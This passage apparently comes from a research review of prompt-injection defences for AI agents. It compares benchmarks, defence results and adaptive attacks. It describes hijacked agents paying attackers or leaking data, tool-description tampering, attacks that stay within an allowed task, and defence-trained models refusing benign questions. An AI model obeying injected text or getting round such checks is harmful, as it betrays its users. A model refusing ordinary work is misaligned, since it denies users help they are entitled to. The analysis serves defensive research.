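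They argue against learned filters because the attacker writes the same text the filter reads. They conclude that every such filter has some input with a non-zero probability of getting past it, but their proof sketch does not show how hard such an input would be to find. They add that a 5% attack success rate is not very reassuring when one success can leak a password. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

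Bhattarai and Vu take most seriously the objection that good policies are extremely difficult to write. They answer that cautious rules, with an explicit way to release restricted data when necessary, are worth the occasional wrong block. They aim for a false positive rate below 5% and a loss of less than 10% in task success, but they report no tests of whether their design meets these targets. FIDES lost much more than 10% in task success on most AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o.

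In *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, ElBendary (2026) accepts that code cannot judge meaning and gives that work to a separate layer. Ordinary code checks whether each step has the right format and follows the approved process. Models interpret the text before it reaches those checks, and an optional set of model judges can raise an alarm but cannot approve anything.

ElBendary illustrates the design with a system that screens job applicants. Code can check that a score used only permitted information, such as experience and qualifications. But if hidden text in a résumé makes the model record ten years' experience instead of one, the false value still has the right format. ElBendary acknowledges that attacks can cross from text into structured data in this way, and that structural checks cannot make up for a weak semantic layer.

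Tran and colleagues give semantic judgments more authority. Software beside each agent intercepts its messages and tool calls. A router then sends clear-cut cases to fixed rules and the rest to a semantic engine, which can allow, deny or change an action, or refer it to a person. The policies draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on who shares which information about whom, with whom and on what terms. Code can check many of these conditions exactly if the sender, recipient and type of information have correct labels.

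The agent cannot ignore the semantic engine's verdict in this design, but the verdict may still be wrong. The router can also misclassify a dangerous action as routine, in which case the action never reaches the semantic engine. Tran and colleagues present the design as a starting point for research and leave accurate routing as an open problem.

If an action needs approval from both the fixed rules and a model judge, the rules still limit the damage when an attacker fools the judge, but if the judge can override the rules, the attacker only has to fool the judge. The drawback of requiring both approvals is that the judge cannot correct a rule that blocks legitimate work, as happened in AgentTrust. An organisation could let a judge decide on small payments, where it can tolerate some mistakes, and have code refuse any payment large enough to cause serious harm.

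### Limits on accumulated activity

Some attacks use only permitted actions but repeat them too often. For example, an attacker might plant a log entry that leads an agent to restart a service again and again. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service offline. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by limiting how much risk an agent may accumulate during a task. It uses quantitative risk-based access control, an idea from a 2004 report by scientific advisers to the US government.

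Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request, extracts explicit limits, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum number of emails, and assigns the request to a category of similar past tasks. Each category has a list of permitted tools and three thresholds, which cover total tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and tokens used. Each threshold is normally set at the 95th percentile of past runs. RATION tracks the three counts separately, so its "risk" is a set of counts, not a probability of harm.

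Deterministic code enforces the policy. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool not on the list. When a call would exceed one of the three thresholds, the code holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises that threshold by half. A hijacked agent that keeps proposing the call can eventually get it through, so these thresholds slow an attack but may not stop it.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks. They used GPT-5.4 for DTap, which covers 14 kinds of work, and GPT-4.1 for the other three. The past runs came from other tasks in the same benchmark.

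| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RATION | Clean utility, no defence | Clean utility, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

Most of the protection came from fairly ordinary rules. On AgentDyn, explicit limits on single calls reduced attack success from 53.7% to 22.4%, and those on totals reduced it to 9.1%. The list of permitted tools brought it down to 5.9%, and the thresholds from past runs to 1.4%. On DTap's telecom tasks, attack success was 6.4% with or without the thresholds.

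RATION also helped when there was no attacker. An undefended agent took unsafe steps in 10 of 12 web tasks where the requested page was missing, usually by probing parts of the site the user had not mentioned. With RATION, the agent took no unsafe steps in those tasks, and it still completed every task when the page was available.

The thresholds depend on having suitable past runs. When Du and colleagues used runs of invented requests instead, attack success hardly changed, but clean utility on ASB fell from 80.0% to 48.3%.

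RATION assumes that attackers cannot change the descriptions of the agent's tools. When the researchers tuned attacks against RATION on the telecom tasks, their success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Every successful attack from the automated searches had altered a tool description. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the rate to 1.2%, even after the researchers tuned the attacks again.

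## What fixed benchmarks show

Most of the attack success rates quoted so far come from AgentDojo or a few similar benchmarks. A fixed benchmark uses tasks and attacks written in advance, and the attacks do not change in response to the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues intended AgentDojo as a framework that others would extend with new attacks, "not meant to be a static benchmark", but researchers often run only the attack template that came with it.

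### How AgentDojo scores a defence

AgentDojo simulates four environments: a workspace (email, calendar and files), a Slack channel, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has a state, which records every message, booking or payment, and tools that read or change that state. A user task consists of a request and a function in ordinary code that checks whether the agent fulfilled it. An injection task consists of an attacker's goal and a function that checks whether the attacker achieved it. Placeholders in the environment, such as the body of an email, mark where the benchmark inserts the attacker's text.

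When the agent in the earlier bill-paying example stops, one function checks for the correct payment and the other for a transfer to the attacker.

The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The banking environment has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, giving 144 cases. The first version of the benchmark had 629 cases across all environments. Researchers run the user tasks alone to measure clean utility, then run the pairs to measure the attack success rate and the utility under attack, which is the share of attack cases in which the agent still completes the user's task. They compare all three figures with the same agent's results without the defence.

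AgentDojo's default attack is a message telling the agent to carry out the attacker's goal before the user's task. Against GPT-4o in 2024, attacks succeeded in 92% of Slack cases but in none of the cases for one travel goal, booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailing the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent often did only one of the two, which the benchmark counts as a failed attack. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect an agent's lack of skill. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo checks whether the agent can achieve the attacker's goal at all, by giving it that goal as an ordinary request.

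### InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests only what an agent does immediately after reading an injection. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, which range from making bank transfers to unlocking the user's front door, to get 1,054 cases. Each case starts after the agent has fetched the contaminated text, such as reviews of a doctor. The attack succeeds if the agent next calls the attacker's chosen tool. For data theft, the agent must also send on the stolen data, which GPT-4 invents for the test. Attacks on an agent based on GPT-4 succeeded in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the injection began with an order to ignore all earlier instructions. The benchmark does not measure whether the agent completes the user's task, so a defence that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score.

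*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more routes of attack. Attackers can tamper with the user's prompt, the agent's memory and the system prompt, as well as tool results. The benchmark includes ten scenarios and more than 400 tools. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tools.

### AgentDyn and open-ended tasks

In AgentDojo, an agent can plan almost every task from the user's request alone. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. The documents in AgentDojo also rarely contain instructions that the agent ought to follow. Both features favour defences that fix the plan in advance or ignore every instruction in outside text.

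AgentDyn has 560 attack cases and 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. The attacker's text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as an advertising banner on a web page.

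The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the agent. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool call. The tool filter is an allowlist chosen at the start. DRIFT sets limits from an initial plan and then checks departures from it.

| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
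| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Protect AI's filter | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

Every defence that brought attack success below 5% also reduced the agent's clean utility by at least 23 percentage points. Protect AI's filter and PIGuard could not distinguish helpful instructions from attacks. Prompt Guard 2 did not interfere with ordinary tasks, but it discards the whole tool result when it detects an injection, so utility fell sharply under attack. The tool filter blocked tools that the agent later needed. Progent's mistakes about permissions built up over long runs, although the agent still completed 25% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

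CaMeL's zero scores are partly due to its fixed plan, but missing policies may also have contributed. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks.

Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injections, had the best balance, with 55.0% clean utility and 9.0% attack success. The original Llama model completed 10% of tasks. Security training alone is unlikely to explain so large a gain, so the original model may also have struggled with something else in the test, such as calling tools in the right format.

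Li, Wen and colleagues conclude that almost all existing defences are either insecure or too restrictive. Later results are better. RATION, for example, stopped nearly all AgentDyn attacks and lowered clean utility by five points. AgentDyn is stronger evidence about utility than about security, because it uses AgentDojo's default attack and its developers acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. They focused on older models because newer ones had probably been trained on that attack. They also told the agent never to ask for confirmation, so the figures do not cover products in which a user approves important actions.

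### Errors in the benchmarks

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a simple sanitiser, an ordinary model prompted to remove suspicious instructions from tool results. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut attack success from 57.7% to 0.0%, while clean utility fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. They took the perfect score as a sign that the benchmark was too easy. Their stronger attacks raised attack success against the sanitiser to 30% on the Slack tasks.

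They also found scoring errors. Some AgentDojo injections overwrite the items and amounts in the bill that the agent is supposed to pay, so no agent could complete the task. In one Slack task, the check requires exactly one new message in the recipient's inbox, so it fails an agent that sends the right summary and then another message. Correcting such cases raised the undefended agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

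ASB's main problem is that it adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent did not choose them, then counts their use as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let an undefended GPT-4o agent choose from the full set of tools, which still included the attacker's, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. Progent's large reduction on ASB therefore probably started from an inflated baseline. ASB's measure of utility is also weak because it only checks which tools the agent called, so a Llama model got a perfect score by calling every available tool.

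In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes spending several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding attacks. The resulting code, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, also leaves out some low-quality tasks. AgentDojo's maintainers have since adopted most of the fixes.

"AgentDojo" scores in different papers may come from different tests. *SecOPD* (2026) uses a version with 949 cases, while *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) still uses 629.

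### Learning the look of an attack

A defence can also do well on a benchmark by learning what attacks usually look like. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, using only harmless prompts. They tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in its original form and after StruQ or SecAlign training, along with five separate filters.

In the position test, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions and an instruction to answer both. Any response from which no answer could be extracted counted as a "refusal", including empty or badly formatted ones. The table shows refusal rates on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

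| Model | Training | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Original | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | Original | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The pattern was similar on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the refusal rate for the second question reached 74%. When a prompt contained five questions, the response rate of the StruQ version of Mistral dropped sharply from the second question onwards, while the original model's stayed steady.

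The 90% figure for Llama is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama's prompt put the second question in a separate section for input data, where StruQ and SecAlign train models to ignore instructions, so the model was largely doing what it had been trained to do. Mistral's prompt put both questions in the same instruction, so Mistral's refusals are better evidence that the model had learned to ignore whatever came last. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that SecAlign's training examples always put the injection at the end.

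The second test used 113 harmless prompts from Li and Liu's collection, each containing three words common in attacks. The filters classified these prompts, the same prompts without the three words, and a separate collection of ordinary harmless ones. The table shows how often each filter raised a false alarm.

| Filter | Ordinary prompts | With trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
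| Protect AI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li, Yu and colleagues report that a single trigger word raises false alarms by up to 50%. That figure comes from LakeraGuard, whose rate rose from 9.1% to 58.5%, but the prompts that produced the higher rate contained three trigger words and came from a different collection. The last column gives a fairer comparison because only the trigger words changed. Removing them cut false alarms by 30 points for Protect AI's filter, 11 for LakeraGuard and 1 for Deepset. Trigger words do cause some false alarms, but for most of these filters other features of the prompts matter more.

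The trained models also classified each of the 113 prompts as an attack or not. The original Llama model wrongly flagged 8 of them, compared with 14 after StruQ training and 18 after SecAlign. The original Mistral model wrongly flagged 3, compared with 17 after StruQ and none after SecAlign.

The third claim is that defence training harms performance on unfamiliar topics. Average accuracy across three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama with StruQ, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. However, most of the reported averages match those from the two-question test, so they include the second questions that the models ignored. Accuracy on the first MMLU question alone still fell by 8 to 16 points, which suggests a smaller but real loss.

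Shortcuts like these arise because training rewards correct labels, regardless of which feature the model uses to produce them. Li, Yu and colleagues state the condition for a shortcut as *I*(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ *I*(intent(*x*); *z*). Here *z* is the label, φ(*x*) is a surface feature of the prompt, such as the position of an instruction, and *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This condition is stronger than necessary, because a shortcut only needs to predict the label nearly as well as intent does and be easier to learn. It also cannot hold if intent determines the label, because no feature could then reveal more about the label than intent does.

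Training on examples in which the cue and the label disagree can stop a model from relying on a shortcut. PIGuard and Meta-SecAlign were trained this way, so the position results may not apply to Meta-SecAlign.

The experiment used small, older models that answered questions without tools, so it does not measure how often an agent would abandon real work. It also included no attacks, so it does not show how easily an attacker could avoid the learned cues. The filter results fit those from AgentDyn, which has a full agent loop. Protect AI's filter raised many false alarms in this experiment and stopped nearly all work in AgentDyn, while Prompt Guard 2 raised few false alarms and preserved clean utility in AgentDyn.

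### How a low attack success rate can mislead

Sometimes the model resists the attacks without a defence. In tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no AgentDojo attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, so even a defence that did nothing would have shown a 0% attack success rate. The agent often put off financial actions when details were missing, so the researchers added a prompt saying it had enough information to act. Zhan and colleagues had a similar problem because about 30% of their attacker instructions lacked a necessary detail, such as the currency for a Bitcoin sale, and they rewrote those instructions. Sapien's developers avoided the problem by assuming that the attacker already controlled the agent.

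The test attacks may also resemble those in the defence's training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors trained on a model's internal activations, using 18 collections of prompts. The area under the ROC curve was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher when the test examples came from the same collections as the training data than when they came from a collection left out of training. A classifier could identify which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a detector can score well partly by recognising the source. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that changing a prompt's structure, such as by wrapping it to look like a tool result, mainly increased false alarms. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 14 of 37 attack papers used automated optimisation to write the attacks, but most evaluations of defences used hand-written templates.

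A defence can also prevent attacks by preventing work, as CaMeL did on AgentDyn.

An average attack success rate can hide a complete failure in one environment. If a defence stops every AgentDojo attack except those in Slack, where every attack succeeds, the overall rate falls as the other environments contribute more cases.

| Environment | Cases in 2024 version | Cases in 949-case version | Successful attacks in either |
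|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 240 | 560 | 0 |
| Banking | 144 | 144 | 0 |
| Travel | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Slack | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Overall attack success | 16.7% | 11.1% | – |

The defence appears to improve from 16.7% to 11.1% between versions, although it behaves the same in both. Weighting the four environments equally, as AgentDyn does with its three, would give 25%. A company could not tell from any of these figures that its Slack agent was defenceless.

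Attacks also differ in the harm they do and in how often they work. CAISI measured an average success rate of 57% across five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. When it tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every try at every goal had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded at least once, so some goals must be much harder to achieve than others. An attacker who can choose will pick the easy ones.

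Finally, a benchmark's check may miss a hijacked agent. AgentDojo's strict check counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the specified goal with the required arguments. An agent that tries to pay the attacker but gets the account number wrong therefore counts as safe. *Render Before Reading* adds a relaxed score that includes such attempts. Reading the records can also expose errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used two model judges to review 150 recorded failures and decide whether the agent had failed, the check was wrong or the task was broken. A similar review of attacks recorded as failed could show how many agents had obeyed the attacker but made a mistake.

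### What a fixed benchmark can establish

Fixed benchmarks are well suited to regression testing, checking whether a change has broken something that worked before. A developer can run the same cases before and after changing a model, filter or rule. If attack success rises by more than chance would explain, the change has probably weakened the defence. Benchmarks can also measure how much useful work a defence prevents, if the tasks resemble the agent's real ones. AgentDyn revealed large losses of useful work that had not shown up on AgentDojo.

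A defence's failures on a fixed benchmark are more informative than its successes. If an old, public attack works against a defended agent, the defence has a known weakness that an attacker can exploit without new ideas. An attack success rate of 0% supports a much narrower conclusion. By the Clopper-Pearson formula, if none of 949 independent attacks succeeded, the true success rate would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks drawn in the same way. AgentDojo's cases are not independent, since they reuse the same tasks, goals and attack wording, and a real attacker would not choose attacks at random from that set.

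New attack wording alone can change a benchmark result. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks that were not used to develop it.

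## What happens when attackers adapt

A fixed benchmark measures a defence's average performance against known attacks, but an attacker needs only one attack that works and can search for the one most likely to succeed. A filter could stop every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark and still miss one new wording four times out of five. An attacker who found that wording could use it against every agent with the same filter.

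*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recalls that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke earlier defences for image classifiers, including those published at leading conferences. *AutoDojo* cites a 2020 study that broke thirteen defences even though their developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

In an adaptive test, the attacker tries something, sees how the defended system responds and tries again. One working attack proves that the defence has a vulnerability. The result depends on the attacker's access, effort and skill, so failing to find an attack may only mean that the search was weak.

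### Twelve defences against strong attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve defences. RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers, a training method, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, and include Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google, and MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again.

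| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI's filter | Filter | Above 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Filter | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
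| DataSentinel | Hidden test | Above 80% |
| MELON | Hidden test | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against ten of the twelve defences, using the higher figure for MELON. Meta-SecAlign had let through only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the two prompting defences against injection had let through as little as 1%.

The study gave attackers several advantages. It allows for three levels of access: the model's weights, its output probabilities, or only its text. Attackers facing the four filters could see each filter's verdict and confidence score. The researchers set no limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, however much computation that took. For each defence, they chose the attack method they expected to work best. They also ran a contest for human attackers alongside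 the automated searches.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers because they mostly reused each defence's original test, and those tests differ. An attack on StruQ only had to make the model print a fixed phrase, while an attack on Meta-SecAlign had to make an agent carry out a harmful task. The DataSentinel figure is the model's accuracy on a task the attacker substituted for the user's.

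Their attacks also got past several filters used together, as one would expect if the filters miss many of the same attacks. They still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. None of the twelve defences checks tool calls against a fixed policy. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on semantic controls alone, but it provides no evidence about systems such as Progent and CaMeL.

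### How much of the failure came from adaptation

Some of these defences looked weak even before anyone adapted an attack to them. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, retested StruQ and SecAlign on text tasks without tools. In the original tests, which mainly used one injected instruction to print a fixed phrase, optimised attacks succeeded 4% of the time against StruQ and 0% against SecAlign.

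Jia and colleagues used many different injected tasks and scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how well the model performed the attacker's task. An existing attack that uses the model's weights scored 0.80 and 0.88 against StruQ on two benchmarks, and adapting it to the defence raised both scores to 1.00. Against SecAlign, the scores rose from 0.24 and 0.72 to 0.46 and 0.88 after adaptation. These tests used only 50 and 25 cases, but it is clear enough that the wider choice of injected tasks exposed most of StruQ's weakness before the attack was adapted.

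GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, did badly even when the attacker did not adapt. A known, hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 against it.

The study also shows how a summary score can mislead. Attention Tracker, a detector based on a model's attention patterns, had an area under the ROC curve of 1.00 on both benchmarks, yet it missed 69% of the attacks on one of them. It scored every attack as more suspicious than every clean text, but most of the attacks scored too low to cross its threshold. Against adaptive attacks, it missed up to 96% on one benchmark and 100% on the other.

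Adapting an attack can also make it less effective. When Jia and colleagues adapted the hand-written attack to SecAlign, its score on one benchmark fell from 0.06 to 0.04, perhaps because the new version was about twice as long.

### An attacker who sees only successes

Few attackers can see a filter's confidence score. *AutoDojo* describes a weaker and more realistic attacker, who can plant text where the agent will read it and count how often the attack works. This attacker does not know which defence the agent has or what the user will ask for, so the same text has to work across several requests. A separate model revises the text over six rounds, based only on how many attacks succeeded.

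The researchers tested ten defences on five models in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments, with 389 attack cases. They repeated the test on two of the models, without CaMeL, in AgentDyn's three environments. They left out AgentDojo's workspace because the agents there often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. These are the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Clean utility | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
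|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder before each tool result | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI's filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
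| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard matched CaMeL's perfect score on the fixed attack, but more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks got past it. Attack success more than doubled for Protect AI's filter and nearly tripled for DataFilter. Progent and ROPE did slightly better against the adaptive attack than against the fixed one, partly because the researchers made the search return a new text even when an old one worked better, whereas a real attacker would use the old one.

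The defences that held up differed widely in how much useful work they prevented. Progent lost only two of the 57 ordinary tasks and ROPE lost four, while CaMeL lost more than half of those the undefended agent could do. PIGuard and Protect AI's filter were easy to get past, and they also cut clean utility by a quarter to a half on every model.

Newer models resisted most of the attacks without any defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the adaptive attack succeeded in only 1.8% of cases. But larger models could still be vulnerable. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attack got past it in 8.2% of cases.

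Allowing more rounds helped the attacker slightly. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, success rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve. When the researchers also gave the attacking model PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the model wrote its texts mainly to get past the filter and they became less persuasive to the agent.

The results for Progent and DRIFT probably make both defences look a little stronger than they are. To save money, the researchers tuned the attacks against versions that used one model to write the policies or plans, then measured the attacks' success against versions that used another, GPT-4o. They describe the resulting figures as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

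### Why vague requests are the most exposed

*AutoDojo* also sorts the user tasks by how much each request leaves open. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" is fully specified. A request to pay a bill stored in a file states the action but leaves the amount and recipient to the file. A request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves the action open. The table shows how often the adaptive attack succeeded on GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo.

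| Defence | Action open | Details open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| PIGuard | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| Protect AI's filter | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| DataFilter | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| Progent | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| ROPE | 8.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

An attacker has to get the agent to do something visibly different from the user's request when that request names the action and its details. But if the user has told the agent to do whatever a document calls for, the attacker's text can look like part of the task. It does not need to override the user's instructions, so a filter trained to find overriding instructions has little to detect.

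Progent and DRIFT avoid this for a less impressive reason. For many open requests, they permit only tools that read data, so the agent cannot make a payment no matter who asks for it. This stops the attacker, but it can also prevent the agent from completing the tasks on the user's to-do list.

On *AutoDojo*'s three main models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), attack success against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stayed at or below 11% in every group of AgentDojo tasks. Against Progent on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, however, 20.8% of attacks on open-action tasks succeeded (only 5 of 24). On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, 15.8% of attacks on open-action tasks succeeded against Progent and 14.0% against DRIFT, and the agent using Progent completed fewer than 7% of ordinary tasks. ROPE did much better there, with attack success of at most 3.6% in any group, and its agent completed 43.3% of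 ordinary tasks, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent.

The size of the effect is uncertain because AgentDojo has only four open-action tasks in these environments. Three of them are in Slack, where attacks often succeed anyway, and most of the fully specified tasks are in travel, where attacks succeed less often. AgentDyn has more open-action tasks, and the same pattern appears in its GitHub and shopping environments but not in its daily-life environment.

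Vague requests can undermine architectural defences as well as filters. One of AgentDojo's four open-action tasks tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that, in reruns of CaMeL, the planning model sometimes handled this task by writing a program with a branch for each tool. The program was fixed before the agent read the file, as CaMeL requires, but the file's contents determined which branch ran. With CaMeL's policy checks switched off, two injections succeeded this way. In another group of cases without the checks, 138 of 141 injections succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent's utility collapsed.

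### An independent trial of Progent

Rewording an attack cannot change the result of a rule that checks only a payment's recipient. Against a deterministic control, an attacker has to either find a harmful action that the policy allows or influence whatever writes the policy. Narisetty and colleagues tried to make Progent's policy-writing model approve the harmful call.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the policies. It covered eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and was run three times.

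| Environment | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did worse on average than the fixed one. The researchers suspect that the wording aimed at the policy model was less effective on the agent, a trade-off that also appeared when *AutoDojo*'s attacker received more information. In banking, the adaptive attack did better than the fixed one by 1.8 percentage points. Narisetty and colleagues describe this rise as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than the standard deviation they report for either figure. The rise is too small to count as breaking the defence, but it is a reason to test stronger attacks.

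With the fixed attack present, Progent reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

This is weak evidence that Progent resists determined attackers. The agent was so limited that no workspace attack worked even without a defence, and the adaptive attack was a single hand-written template. The researchers are frank about these limits, but they work for LaunchSafe, which has a stake in the result. Their result does agree with that of Progent's own developers, who reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for adaptive attacks on a GPT-4o agent.

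Results from undefended agents suggest that a stronger attacking model could succeed much more often. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compares attacks written by GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 on 80 pairs of AgentDojo tasks. For attacks meant to work across many tasks, using GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini raised success against Qwen3-4B from 10.7% to 45.2%. Against a GPT-5 agent, it raised success from 0.4% to 4.7%, and at least one of four independent attempts worked on 30% of the pairs. A low success rate for one template is therefore weak evidence of what a capable attacking model would achieve.

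In the same study, attacks tuned on Qwen3-4B with access to its weights succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attackers who target a leading model may therefore need to tune their attacks on that model, which gives its provider a chance to notice. None of the agents had a policy-based defence, so the study does not show whether such defences withstand attack.

Fixed rules can also fail when an attacker reaches something the rules' designers assumed was safe, such as the tool descriptions in the tests of RATION.

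### Attacks that stay within the task

Narisetty and colleagues left for later work the question of whether an attack could succeed using only actions that the policy already allows. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such attacks, built at Amazon. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence supports a refund of $1,074.99. The attack succeeds if the agent pays the higher amount. The agent issues a refund either way, so a rule about which tools it may use would not stop the attack.

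The researchers wrote 90 cases of this kind and about 1,400 attacks, and tested seven defences on five models. The table lists DRIFT twice, once in full and once with only its isolator, a model that removes suspicious text from tool results.

| Defence | Clean utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 17.0% |
| Spotlighting | 98.7% | 15.6% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 98.5% | 10.4% |
| DRIFT, isolator only | 98.0% | 6.6% |
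| DRIFT, in full | 88.9% | 7.0% |
| Progent | 74.9% | 15.4% |
| ARGUS | 78.9% | 9.8% |
| CaMeL | 13.3% | 1.3% |

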